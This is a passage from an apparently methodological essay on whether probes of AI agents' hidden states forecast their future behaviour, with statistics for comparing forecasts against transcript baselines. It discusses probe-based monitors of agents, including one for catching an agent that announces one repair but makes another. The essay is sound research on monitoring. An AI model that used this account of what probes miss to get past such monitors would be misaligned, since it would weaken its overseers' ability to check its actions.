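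Bulut then took a larger collection of 192,315 attempts by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and predicted each result from the other attempts at the same problem. The AUROC was 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. This is within the 0.79 to 0.95 range Bulut gives for published probes on hidden states.

Other work on reasoning has likewise found that prediction is weaker within questions than across them. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a measure of the model's certainty had an AUROC of 0.799 overall, where 99% of the pairs compared different questions, but 0.583 between attempts at the same question. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also reports a sharp drop within questions, across models and benchmarks.

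Hidden states can sometimes distinguish correct from wrong attempts at the same problem. Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state so that a new probe could not use differences between problems. This probe's AUROC was 0.490 at token 4 and 0.556 at token 32. Separate probes for each problem did much better on three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 at token 4. In two of those three, the wrong attempts were four to six times shorter than the correct ones because the model sometimes answered with almost no reasoning. The hidden state apparently encoded from the first tokens whether the model would do this, so it contained some information about how the attempt would unfold. The three problems had only 84 of the 2,178 wrong attempts, so they barely affected the average.

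*ReasonOps* (2026) divides complete reasoning traces into labelled operations and uses them to predict correctness. Its within-problem AUROC is about 0.70, compared with 0.55 for trace length. A predictor that has the complete trace can detect mistakes the model has already made, so the result shows that attempts at the same problem differ visibly by the end, but not that their outcomes were predictable early on.

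EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues average scores across tasks, weighting each task by its number of success-failure pairs. A task with five successes and five failures therefore gets a weight of 25, while one with nine successes and one failure gets only 9. A signal confined to rare failures, like the one Bulut found, can disappear in this average, which is a good reason to publish the scores of individual tasks too.

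### Difficulty is information about the future

One can object that the within-task comparison discards genuine foresight. Before an agent generates its first token, all its runs of a task have the same hidden state, so every forecast from that state, even the best possible one, has a within-task AUROC of exactly 0.5. But if the agent will solve the task in seven out of ten attempts, a hidden state that encodes "70%" contains correct and useful information about the future.

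*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) provides evidence that a model's hidden states encode its own chance of success, and not just how hard a problem looks in general. Its probes use activations from before the model generates anything to predict whether it will succeed on maths and coding problems. The difficulty they detect is specific to the model and differs systematically from human judgments of difficulty.

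The objection seems right to me, but it supports only a claim about the task and the model, not about the run. Such a probe has skill relative to the overall base rate but none relative to the task's own base rate. Someone who says that an agent anticipates the program it is about to write is claiming skill relative to the task's own base rate.

A low within-task score can also mean that the outcome is not yet determined. Bulut cut reasoning traces partway through and had the model continue from each cut several times under a token limit. Of the 148 cuts with mixed results in the first four attempts, 55 had three to five successes in eight attempts after four more were run. For such states, even a perfect forecast would put the chance of success close to 50%, and no probe could predict which continuation would succeed.

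Which kind of information is more useful depends on the decision. Difficulty helps with choosing which tasks to attempt, how many tokens to use on each and which model to run. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 500 tasks with a limit of 2 million tokens. Trying the tasks in rotation solved 53 on average. Choosing them by their estimated chance of success per token, based partly on another model's results, solved 162. A policy given the true success rates solved 173. Every policy except rotation also used each task's average token use from the recorded runs, which a new user would not have. Counting solved tasks also favours policies that skip the hard ones.

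Stopping a run that is going wrong requires information about that run. In replays with Laguna-XS.2, adding an early monitor to the allocation policy did not increase the number of tasks solved. The study estimates that a monitor would need a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 for stopping runs at turn 5 to help with a 10-million-token budget, and about 0.93 with a 5-million-token budget. The early monitors in the study reached 0.50 to 0.55.

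An alarm based on task difficulty can trigger retries on the wrong tasks. Shi and Assunção give an example in which an agent solves easy tasks 90% of the time and hard ones 10%. The alarm goes off on the hard tasks, where a second attempt will probably fail too, and misses the rare failures on easy tasks, nearly all of which a retry would fix. Consistent with this, *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that stopping runs after an alarm and restarting from scratch raised the share of solved tasks only from 66.6% to 66.8%. The paper's own restart method reached 71.8%, so the gain depended on how the agent restarted as well as on the alarm.

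Saving tokens is a less demanding goal. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used probes on hidden states to stop small agents early in a crafting game and a simulated online shop. In the best case, this saved 60% of the generated tokens while keeping about 90% of the successful runs. After the first round, the probes predicted failure with an AUROC of up to 0.86, pooled over tasks. A predictor based on behaviour was barely better than chance at that point, but its inputs were features such as text length and the number of error messages, with no description of the task. The probes' early lead may therefore come from detecting hard tasks.

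The savings are real even if they come from predicting task difficulty. In that case, however, most of the lost successes will probably be on hard tasks that the agent solves only occasionally, and the user could save even more by not starting those tasks. Ruan and colleagues ran every task four or eight times, so a within-task score on the same data would show how much of the 0.86 reflects differences between runs rather than between tasks.

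## What hidden states add to the visible record

Suppose the program fails at step 20 in two runs of the same task. In the first, the agent has just written how it will repair the bug. In the second, it has written that it still doesn't understand the error. A probe that ranks the first run higher would pass the tests described so far, but so would a forecaster who had only the transcript.

A stricter test is whether hidden states improve a forecast that already uses the visible record: the past states, the agent's actions, its text and the step number.

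### Granger's test and conditional probing

Economists ask the same question about pairs of time series. In 1969, Clive Granger proposed that one series "causes" a second if adding the first's past to all other available information, including the second's own past, improves forecasts of the second. This is a test of predictive value, despite the word "causes". For example, a barometer's past readings can improve forecasts of rain, although moving its needle would not change the weather.

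Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, worked out a version for probes. Researchers train one probe on a baseline B, which here would be the visible record, and another on B joined with the hidden state h. The difference in their performance is the result. If the score is log loss, it estimates the conditional information

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

Here Y is the future state, and V is the family of allowed forecasters, such as all logistic regressions. H_V(Y | B) is the lowest average log loss that any forecaster in V can achieve using B.

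It is more common to train one probe on h alone and another on B alone, then compare them. This penalises the hidden state for lacking information that the baseline already supplies. Hewitt and colleagues show this with ELMo, an older language model, using a word's part of speech as the target and the word itself as the baseline. By the common method, the first layer had 0.20 bits more information about the target than the baseline, and the second had 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent loss between the layers was therefore information that the word already provides.

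An example with 1,000 moments when an agent's program fails shows how much the two methods can differ. At each moment, the transcript shows whether the agent has named the faulty function, and the hidden state encodes some other yes/no feature.

| Function named in transcript | Hidden feature | Moments | Tests pass 10 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 250 | 225 |
| yes | no | 250 | 175 |
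| no | yes | 250 | 75 |
| no | no | 250 | 25 |

The best forecasts from each source have these scores:

| Forecast based on | Log loss (bits) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1.000 | 0.25 |
| Hidden feature | 0.971 | 0.24 |
| Transcript | 0.722 | 0.16 |
| Transcript and hidden feature | 0.675 | 0.15 |

The hidden feature predicts much worse than the transcript, so the common method would give it a negative result. Yet adding it to the transcript cuts log loss by 0.047 bits, more than the 0.029 bits it cuts when used alone. With the transcript as the reference forecast, the combined model has a skill of about 0.06 on either score.

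### Fitting the two models

For a coding agent, the visible-record model could use the latest test result in the transcript and how old it is, the step number, the recent actions and the text of the last few messages. The combined model uses these inputs plus the hidden states. If researchers know the true present label, they should give it to both models. They then fit both models to the same training tasks and compare their predictions at each moment in tasks that neither model has used.

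The combined model may well predict worse than the visible-record model on new tasks, because the hidden state's 2,048 extra inputs give it many ways to fit noise. In theory it could do at least as well by giving those inputs no weight. A simpler option is to train a probe on the hidden state first and add only its output to the visible-record model. The probe outputs used to fit the combined model must come from probes that were not trained on the same tasks. Otherwise the outputs would look more reliable than they are on new tasks, and the combined model would give them too much weight.

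How good the visible-record model should be is a much harder question. With an unlimited one, hidden states would add nothing at all. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, note that a language model's hidden states are a deterministic function of the text so far. Anyone who has the complete text and the weights can recompute them, so no probe can beat the best possible forecast from the text. (An observer who sees only part of the text, for instance the commands but not the reasoning, is in a different position. Hidden states can then contain information that the observer's record lacks.)

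Hewitt and colleagues answer this objection with the example of an encrypted document. In the mathematical sense, it contains as much information about its topic as the original, but a reader without the key can use only the original. Similarly, a neural network can make the information in its input easier to use, and their measure accounts for this by restricting the forecasters to a family V. A positive result therefore means only that hidden states add something for forecasters in V.

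This makes it easy to get a positive result that has little to do with the future. Suppose the visible-record model uses word counts and a linear probe uses hidden states. The transcript lists failing tests and, some pages earlier, shows the agent's last edit. Word counts don't capture the fact that the edit touched the function those tests call. The hidden states may already encode that connection, and the probe would then predict better by decoding a present fact that any competent programmer could work out from the transcript.

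The visible-record model needs about as much capacity as the network and the probe combined. It could be another language model of similar size, trained on the same tasks to forecast the result from the transcript. If the probe predicts no better than this model, the hidden states were a convenient summary of the text. If it still predicts better, they probably reflect something that is hard to infer from the text without the agent's weights, such as which of two plausible repairs the agent tends to choose.

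### Brain scans and earlier button presses

Neuroscientists long disputed whether brain activity adds anything to a very simple visible record. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) reports one of the button-press experiments described earlier. A stream of letters on a screen served as a clock, and participants reported which letter they had seen when they decided. Activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, predicted the choice 7 seconds before the reported decision. Because the scanner's signal lags behind brain activity, the paper estimates that the predictive activity began up to 10 seconds before the decision.

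The accuracy was modest. The paper shows it only in graphs, but a later review, *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, gives it as 55–60%, where chance is 50%. A replication, *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using UItra-High Field fMRI*, reached 57%.

People are poor at choosing at random, so their last choice helps predict their next one. In *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, Lages and Jaworska (2012) repeated a brain-scanning study's button-press task with 20 students and no scanner, and trained a classifier to predict each press from the one before. The classifier was right 61.6% of the time for the 12 students whose choices were balanced enough to meet the original study's criterion. In a second experiment, people secretly chose whether to add or subtract two numbers, and the previous choice predicted the next with 64.1%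 accuracy. The corresponding brain study had reached 61% accuracy using one brain region and 71% using another.

These figures are uncertain. The 95% interval around the 61.6% runs from 52% to 72%, and accuracy for individual students ranged from 27% to 82%. With 19 of the 20 students included, the average was 55.4%, which was not significantly above chance.

Lages and Jaworska say that their results are not enough to dismiss the brain findings. They are right, and would be even with far more data, because two equally accurate forecasts may rest on the same information or on completely different information.

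In *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (2014), members of the original group accepted that the previous choice predicted the next about 62–64% of the time in their own data. They denied that the scanner had just picked up activity left over from the previous press. Arithmetic supports them, because if the previous press predicts the next with 63% accuracy, a leftover signal would have to reveal the previous press with about 88% accuracy to predict the next with 60%. When they trained their classifier on the previous choice instead of the coming one, it found no predictive signal, and the difference between the two analyses was significant.

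This is good evidence against a simple leftover signal, but neither paper tested the choices and the brain signals together. One could fit a model to the earlier choices and then add the brain signals. Lages and Jaworska recommend a similar remedy, analysing equal numbers of all four combinations of previous and current choice so that the previous choice alone can't predict the current one.

The joint test would need a more sensitive measure than accuracy. Suppose that the last press predicts the next with 62% accuracy, the scan does so with 60%, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the best guess is still the one based on the last press, so combining them leaves accuracy at 62%. But log loss falls from 0.958 to 0.931 bits, a gain of nearly all the 0.029 bits that the scan provides on its own. Someone who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the scan added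 nothing.

### The next five moves of a game-playing agent

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) tests whether adding an agent's "inner state" to visible information improves predictions of its moves. The agents played Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto target squares. One predictor received the current board and the agent's current move, and another also received the inner state. Both had to predict the next five moves, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right.

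MuZero is an agent that searches through simulated futures before each move. Using its inner state raised prediction accuracy from 40% to 87%, but that inner state was the sequence of moves MuZero had explored most in its search. The result shows that MuZero usually follows its explicit plan, and has little bearing on whether a vector of activations contains a plan.

The more relevant agents are DRC, a recurrent network that behaves as if it plans although it has no built-in search, and IMPALA, an ordinary network that performs poorly on planning problems. Chung and colleagues report that hidden states moderately improve predictions for both, although they call the improvement for IMPALA minimal in their conference slides. They leave open whether the activations store plans or simply describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw image. Since an agent that doesn't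 plan has no plans to store, the improvement for IMPALA makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

DRC also has a memory, while the baseline used only the current board and move. Some of DRC's improvement could therefore come from information about the agent's earlier actions, which a fuller visible record would include.

The researchers also painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. The hidden states of DRC and IMPALA didn't improve these predictions. Chung and colleagues suggest that these agents ignore the colour because it doesn't affect their reward. This can't be the whole explanation, because the predictor also received the board as input, including the blue square. If the hidden state had encoded the agent's route in a usable form, the predictor could have used it to determine whether the route crossed that square.

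The best forecasts for DRC and IMPALA did not use the agents' hidden states. Chung and colleagues trained a model of the game, let a copy of the agent play five moves in it, and gave the predictor the result. This worked better than even MuZero's explicit plans. When they deliberately made the model inaccurate, predictions of the agent's moves generally worsened more with this method than with explicit plans. An agent's own policy can therefore be part of a very strong reference forecast if someone can simulate its surroundings well. That is feasible for Sokoban and many coding tasks, but much harder for a robot in a busy kitchen.

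Later experiments on DRC altered its hidden states directly, which is a better way to find out whether they contain plans.

### A baseline that knows only the step number

In *Plans Fade Fast*, the study of household tasks mentioned earlier, the probe scored 84.7% and the step number scored 57.5%. The probe also explained 56.6% of the variation in a plan's influence that remained after accounting for the step number. Hidden states clearly add information to the step number, but the step number is a tiny part of the transcript, and a comparison that included more of the visible record could give a different result.

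A much more demanding baseline would be a regression on the step number, the share of the text taken up by the agent's stated plan, and the number of the plan's words that recur in recent messages. The last two are easy to count, and the way the study measures the plan's influence suggests including them. Researchers replay the same actions and observations to the model twice, once with the exchange in which the agent stated its plan and once without it. They then measure the distance between the two resulting hidden states by the angle between them. Averaged over layers, this distance dropped from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. As the paper says, the two histories also differ in length, and the agent's later messages can repeat parts of the plan.

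The 84.7% score is also for estimating a quantity at the current step, not forecasting a later one. The probe takes the hidden state from the replay that includes the plan and predicts the distance between that state and its counterpart at the same step in the second replay. Its input is therefore one of the two states used to calculate the target. The probe could still be useful because it avoids the time needed to run the second replay, but its score doesn't show that the hidden state contains information about a later step. The score may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the layer using all the tasks, including those they later tested on.

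### Probes against the strongest baseline without hidden states

Subhnil and colleagues took more care with their baselines. They had two reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, attempt nearly 36,000 hard maths problems, usually four times each, and trained a probe to detect whether an attempt's final answer was correct. They decided beforehand that the probe would count as using information in the hidden states only if its AUROC exceeded the strongest baseline's by at least 0.05.

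The baselines used eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences, the position of the final answer and how often the model checked or abandoned earlier work.

| AUROC for a correct answer | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on text features | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Boosted decision trees on text features | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.814 | 0.809 |

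The probe beats the logistic regression by 0.059 and 0.071 on the two models, so it would have passed against that baseline. Its lead over the decision trees, which use the same features, is only about 0.036, and it fails for both models. The decision trees are the fairer comparison because the probe is a small transformer.

Adding the probe's output to the text features raised the AUROC by 0.037 for the smaller model and 0.041 for the larger, with intervals that exclude zero. By Granger's standard, the hidden states add information to these features. The combined scores are only 0.002 and 0.004 above those of the probe alone, so the probe had already captured nearly everything useful in the text features. None of the eleven features measures whether the mathematics is right, and a second model that checked the working might close the gap or reverse it. The attempts were also complete when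 the probe scored them, so this tests error detection rather than forecasting.

The hidden states did worse at a task that is closer to forecasting. Many failed attempts could still have succeeded until a certain step, but almost never after it. Subhnil and colleagues located that step by having the model continue each attempt many times from different points, then trained probes to find it in the finished attempt. Their baseline used only the attempt's length and picked the step a fixed fraction of the way through. It came within two steps of the right one 46.9% of the time, and none of the ten probes for the 4B model did better.

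Averaging the outputs of five probes beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of two versions, so the hidden states probably contain a little information beyond length. The labels are noisy because they depend on a few continuations at each point. The probes also often received hidden states from slightly too early in the text because of a data collection error. A better-run test might therefore find a stronger signal.

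Another of their experiments shows how much a result can depend on the form of the information. They tried to distinguish problems that the model had almost no chance of solving from those where it had gone wrong partway. For the 8B model, the strongest baseline without hidden states had an AUROC of 0.666, and a classifier on the hidden states had 0.646. The same classifier reached 0.721 on the output of transcoders, separately trained networks that turn a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. This output is computed from the activations alone, so it can't contain any information about the problem that they lack.

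### When the transcript already contains the plan

If an agent writes out its plan, the hidden representation of that plan may matter a great deal even when adding hidden states to the transcript doesn't improve the forecast at all. A written plan can influence a language model's next action only through the activations it produces, so an agent that follows its plan should encode it somewhere in those activations, whether or not the plan also appears in the transcript.

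The stricter test also favours agents that write little. If two agents plan equally far ahead but only one writes out its plans, only the other's hidden states will add predictive information to the visible record. Asking an agent to think aloud could therefore eliminate a positive result without reducing the agent's ability to plan.

This is a good reason not to treat a null result as evidence that an agent doesn't plan, but it doesn't justify a claim that rests on a probe's score alone. If the transcript supports an equally good forecast, the hidden state may simply encode text that the model has just processed. Testing whether the agent uses that encoding requires interventions.

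Hidden states may be useful for monitoring an agent even if they only duplicate information in the transcript. The agent already computes them as it works, so running a linear probe on them takes almost no extra compute, whereas having a second language model analyse every transcript takes a lot.

Hidden states would be most useful when an agent's text poorly predicts what it will do, for example when the agent announces one repair but makes another. Such moments may be too rare to affect an average over all steps. Researchers could look for them by selecting the steps where the probe and the visible-record model strongly disagree. Counting how often each forecast is right at those steps would show whether the hidden states predicted the agent's behavior better than the text did.

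## Uncertainty in a difference between two forecasts

In the Brier example, the probe scores 0.005 better than persistence. Whether this could be luck depends on the number of independent cases, which is usually far smaller than the number of forecasts. Silva and colleagues collected 22.4 million hidden states from only 1,231 tasks.

### How many independent cases there are

Neighbouring steps of a run share nearly all their text, and their forecasts overlap. At a horizon of 10 steps, the forecasts from steps 20 and 21 share nine of their ten steps. In the 60-step run from the first section, one repair causes all 10 of persistence's errors at this horizon, and it causes 20 errors at a horizon of 20 steps. Runs of the same task are also alike because they start from the same bug.

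A standard formula converts this similarity into an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of moments in the test set and m is the number per task. Each moment has a difference between the probe's error and the reference's, and ρ is the average correlation between these differences for two moments of the same task.

Suppose the test set has 100 tasks with 10 runs each and 20 moments per run, which makes 20,000 moments. If the correlation ρ between error differences within a task is 0.2, these moments give about as much information as 490 independent ones. Suppose also that the probe's squared error is 0.01 higher than that of persistence in the 90% of moments when the test result stays the same, and 0.14 lower in the 10% when it changes. The probe's average advantage is then 0.005, with a standard deviation of 0.045. Treating all 20,000 moments as independent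 gives a 95% interval of 0.0044 to 0.0056. Using 490 instead gives an interval of 0.001 to 0.009.

Recording ten times as many moments per run would raise the effective sample size only from 490 to 499, while doubling the number of tasks would double it.

### Resampling whole tasks

Researchers can estimate this uncertainty without knowing ρ. They score the probe and the reference at the same moments and take the difference at each one. They then draw tasks at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the test set, including all of a task's moments each time they draw it. They average the differences in this new set and repeat the process thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these averages. For AUROC or a skill score, they recompute both forecasts' scores on each draw before taking the difference.

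Resampling whole tasks lets the interval account for the correlation between overlapping forecasts and between similar runs without modeling it. But the interval treats the trained probe as fixed. To include the variation that comes from the choice of training tasks, researchers would also have to retrain the probe on resampled training tasks.

Maheshwari used this method with 10,000 draws to check the comparison of video models with their copying controls. Each video supplied about 38 of the 27,000 trials on average. The table shows how far the 95% interval extends on either side of the estimate for each unit of resampling.

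| Quantity | Trial (27,000) | Stretch of activity (4,425) | Video (704) | Person filmed (352) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1, accuracy | 0.0053 | 0.0078 | 0.0112 | 0.0119 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, gain over control | 0.0066 | 0.0082 | 0.0107 | 0.0106 |
| V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, accuracy | 0.0060 | 0.0069 | 0.0080 | 0.0088 |
| V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, gain over control | 0.0068 | 0.0072 | 0.0079 | 0.0082 |

Resampling by video instead of by trial made the intervals up to 2.12 times as wide, with the largest increase for V-JEPA 2.1's accuracy. For that score, the 27,000 trials gave about as much precision as 6,000 independent ones. Resampling by person widened the intervals only slightly more, so the video was a large enough unit. With coding agents, one could check whether resampling by software project gives wider intervals than resampling by task.

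Keeping each model paired with its control when resampling also matters. The interval for LeWM's accuracy is 0.196 to 0.207, and for its control's accuracy it is 0.203 to 0.213. These overlap, and resampling the two separately would give a difference of −0.007 ± 0.008. The paired interval is −0.010 to −0.003, which excludes zero. It is narrower because the model and its control tend to succeed on the same trials.

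Maheshwari did not resample by video for separate horizons, reasoning that each combination of clip length and horizon has too few videos. This seems overcautious, because no combination has more than three trials from one video, so each must have at least 347 videos. Scaling the overall trial-level interval to the number of trials at each horizon gives a rough margin of error. V-JEPA 2 ViT-L's loss of 0.048 at 1 second is more than twice its margin of about 0.013. Its gain of 0.014 at 1.5 seconds is smaller than its margin of about 0.015, even before allowing for shared videos, so reliable skill begins at 2 seconds.

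### The Diebold–Mariano test

Economists often compare two forecasts with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It uses the ratio

DM = d̄ / (σ̂ / √T)

where d̄ is the average difference in error over T successive forecasts. The estimate σ̂² is the variance of the differences plus twice their covariances at nearby times. A ratio beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

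The covariances are the adjustment for overlapping horizons. As Coroneo and Iacone (2021), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, explain, the errors of an optimal forecast k steps ahead are correlated only up to k − 1 steps apart, so the original test includes the covariances up to that distance. Short series need a further correction, which Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed in 1997. The software company Aptech gives it as multiplying DM by

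√((T + 1 − 2k + k(k − 1)/T) / T)

With 50 forecasts at a horizon of 10 steps, this factor is 0.81, so a ratio of 2.2 shrinks to 1.8 and is no longer significant. At a horizon of 25 steps, the factor is 0.51.

These adjustments may not be enough when the reference is persistence, because its errors are strongly correlated from one step to the next. In the 60-step run, this correlation is 0.87 at a horizon of 10. Coroneo and Iacone simulated comparisons of two equally good forecasts over 50 time steps. In one setting, the test's false-positive rate was 5%, as intended, when successive differences were independent, but it rose to 25% when their correlation was 0.9 and 42% when it was 0.95. The test's rate of detecting a real difference also fell, from 100% to 38%, as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9.

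These simulations already used a small-sample version of the test from earlier work by Coroneo and Iacone. They had used it to find that professional economic forecasters' apparent advantage over a random walk (a persistence forecast) was partly spurious.

The Diebold–Mariano test suits one long, unbroken series, such as weeks of monitoring data from the same agent, if the forecast horizon is short compared with the series. Most agent data instead consist of many short runs. For these, researchers can average the differences within each task and apply an ordinary t-test to the task averages, which needs no correction for overlap.

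### Counting wins

DelSole and Tippett propose a simpler comparison in *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks* (2016). They draw a path that goes up one step whenever forecast A is closer to the outcome and down one whenever forecast B is closer. If each forecast is equally likely to be closer every time, the path is a random walk, and after N comparisons it will be within about 2√N of its starting point 95% of the time. With one comparison for each of 100 tasks, a probe would have to be closer on at least 61 to be significantly better.

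The path can also show when an advantage began. DelSole and Tippett found that El Niño forecasts from the US model CFSv2 became less accurate than those of other models around 1999, probably because new satellite data had changed the model's starting conditions. Someone monitoring an agent could use a similar bend in a plot of a probe's wins to notice that a model update had made the probe less accurate.

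This method counts wins but ignores their size, so it is unsuitable for comparing a probe with plain persistence. In the Brier example, persistence wins narrowly in 90% of moments and loses by much more in the other 10%. The method would favour persistence overwhelmingly, although the probe has the better average score. Damped persistence is a fairer baseline because its forecasts are also hedged.

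Correlated errors are a problem here too. DelSole and Tippett tried several corrections, found that their conclusions depended on which one they used, and recommend the uncorrected test. They argue that even a run of wins caused by correlation can help a forecaster decide which model to rely on next. That is sensible for operational forecasting, but a claim about hidden states needs evidence that could not come from overlapping forecasts alone. Making only one comparison per task largely avoids this problem.

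### When one model contains the other

The previous section compared a model that uses only the visible record with a larger model that also uses the hidden state. These models are nested, meaning that setting the larger model's extra weights to zero turns it into the smaller one. If the hidden state adds nothing, the larger model should do slightly worse on new tasks, because it can use the extra weights to fit noise. An exact tie is therefore some evidence, though weak, that the hidden state helps.

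Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, correct for this noise. If y is the outcome, p₁ the smaller model's forecast and p₂ the larger model's, they average

f = (y − p₁)² − [(y − p₂)² − (p₁ − p₂)²]

which simplifies to 2(y − p₁)(p₂ − p₁). This is positive when the extra information moves the forecast in the direction of the actual outcome. An average more than 1.645 standard errors above zero is significant at the 5% level. For agents, the standard error should come from resampling tasks.

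Clark and West simulated 48 settings in which the extra predictors were useless. A test at the 10% level should give false positives 10% of the time. The median false positive rate was below 1% for the unadjusted test and about 8% for the adjusted one. The unadjusted test is therefore far too strict and will miss real improvements.

Suppose the visible-record model has a Brier score of 0.160, the combined model has 0.162, and the average squared difference between their forecasts is 0.006. The combined model predicts worse, but the adjusted difference is 0.160 − (0.162 − 0.006), or +0.004. If the interval around this adjusted difference excludes zero, the hidden states contain information that the visible-record model lacks, even though the combined model is too noisy to be a better monitor.

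Clark and West base their thresholds partly on tables for up to 20 extra predictors, so the adjustment is better supported when researchers add only the probe's output than when they add all 2,048 entries of the hidden state.

### The best of many layers

Silva and colleagues probed five layers at horizons from 0 to 50, which gives 255 scores for each property, model and benchmark. Their main results are for the best layer. If none of the five layers contained any information, and each AUROC had a standard error of 0.02 with independent errors, the best of the five would average 0.523 rather than 0.5. Errors at different layers of one model are correlated, so the inflation would be smaller, but it could still explain much of the published 0.52 at 50 steps on Verified, though not the 0.60 on Pro. Silva and colleagues also plot every layer, so readers can see how far the best one exceeds the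 others.

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) measured this inflation for models of electrical brain recordings. Choosing the layer by its test score instead of its score on separate validation data raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. In nine cases, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the output layer only because of this choice. The inflation was small in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probed twelve layers per model, averaging between 0.001 and 0.019 depending on the task. When test scores are noisy, a useless layer is more likely to score highest by chance, and one of the benchmarks in the EEG study had only four people in its test set.

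The remedy is to choose the layer on validation tasks, score it once on the test tasks and publish the curves for all layers. If there are too few tasks for a separate validation set, researchers can split the tasks into groups and choose the layer for each group using only the others. They also need to choose the layer for decoded persistence from the same set of layers as the probe's, or the comparison will favour the probe.

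A programming horizon is the longest horizon at which a probe appears to have skill, so it is also the best of many results. If a probe has no skill at any of 50 horizons, separate two-sided tests at the 5% level will still find positive skill at about one of them on average. Neighbouring horizons share most of their outcomes, so these false positives tend to occur together and can look like a real plateau. A simple solution is to test the horizons from shortest to longest and stop at the first that is not significant. This keeps the chance of claiming too long a horizon at or below 5%.

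Layers and properties have no such natural order. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* uses the Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. That study has four layers and four turns, which makes 16 tests for each model, so the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.003 for any result to count as significant.

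### What a null result rules out

If a probe fails to beat its reference, the test may have been too small to detect a difference. The failure-prediction study therefore calculated how strong a signal its near-chance probes could have missed. After excluding runs that were too long to process, the study had 142 tasks with both successful and failed runs in its probe analysis for Laguna-XS.2. Resampling these tasks gave a standard error of 0.0193 for the within-task AUROC.

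Multiplying the standard error by 2.80 gives the smallest effect that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the detection rate. Here the smallest detectable effect is 0.054 above chance (0.5), so the study rules out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more. It leaves 0.53 possible, because a test of this size would miss a true value of 0.53 about two times in three.

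The detectable effect describes a test before its result is known. Afterwards, the confidence interval is a better guide. The average score of 0.513 and the same standard error give an interval of roughly 0.475 to 0.551, so the upper limit here is nearly the same as the detectable effect. If the score had been 0.54, the interval would have extended to 0.578, and the study could not have ruled out 0.56.

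Detecting 0.53 with the same reliability would take about 460 tasks with mixed outcomes instead of 142. More runs per task would help too. If a probe's scores contain no information about the outcome, their standard error is

√(Σ PN(P + N + 1)/12) / Σ PN

where P and N are the numbers of failed and successful runs of each task, and the sums are over tasks. With 100 tasks and five runs of each kind, this is 0.019. With ten of each, it is 0.013. Unlike extra steps from the same run, each extra run provides a new outcome to predict.

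The effect size a study needs to rule out depends on the claim. In that study's replays, stopping bad runs early would have required a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 or more, so the null result is decisive for this purpose. It is much weaker evidence that early hidden states contain no information about how a run will end, because even an AUROC of 0.53 would contradict that claim.

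## Planning in games and text, and the evidence from interventions

"No change" is an obvious forecast of whether a program passes its tests, since it can keep failing them for 30 steps, but a less obvious forecast of an agent's next action. An agent that has just moved left may well move left again, but repeating its last move would be an odd way to forecast a whole route. A probe that predicts routes, moves or words still needs a reference forecast, and the right one depends on what the probe predicts.

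| Future to predict | Simple forecast that the probe should beat |
|---|---|
| Next move in a game | the most frequent move, or the last move repeated |
| Route over many steps | the route decoded earlier, or the shortest route on the visible board |
| Later move in a chess puzzle | the choice of a weaker engine given the same board |
| Word several tokens ahead | the most common token |
| Last word of a couplet | the most common rhyme for the first line's last word |

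The closest equivalent to a persistence forecast is the route decoded earlier. Researchers can decode a route at step 5, delete the moves the agent has made by step 15, and use the rest as a forecast. If a probe at step 15 only matches this forecast, its score isn't evidence that the agent has worked out anything new since step 5.

### Routes in Sokoban

Much of the evidence on represented plans comes from DRC, the recurrent network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban without any built-in search. Bush, Chung and colleagues trained linear probes on DRC's memory in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using levels with an 8 × 8 grid and four boxes. For each square, one probe predicts the direction in which the agent will next step onto it, and another predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. For either probe, the correct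 answer is "never" if the agent won't do this in the rest of the level.

Judging by the published error rates, "never" is correct for about 80% of squares on the first target and 90% on the second. A probe that always answers "never" would therefore have high accuracy, so Bush and colleagues use macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five classes. Each class's F1 score combines precision, the share of squares the probe put in the class that belong there, and recall, the share of squares belonging to the class that the probe found. Always answering "never" gets a macro F1 of only about 0.19 on the box target.

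The table shows averages calculated from the published scores for each class, using the best layer. The baselines are probes on the visible board.

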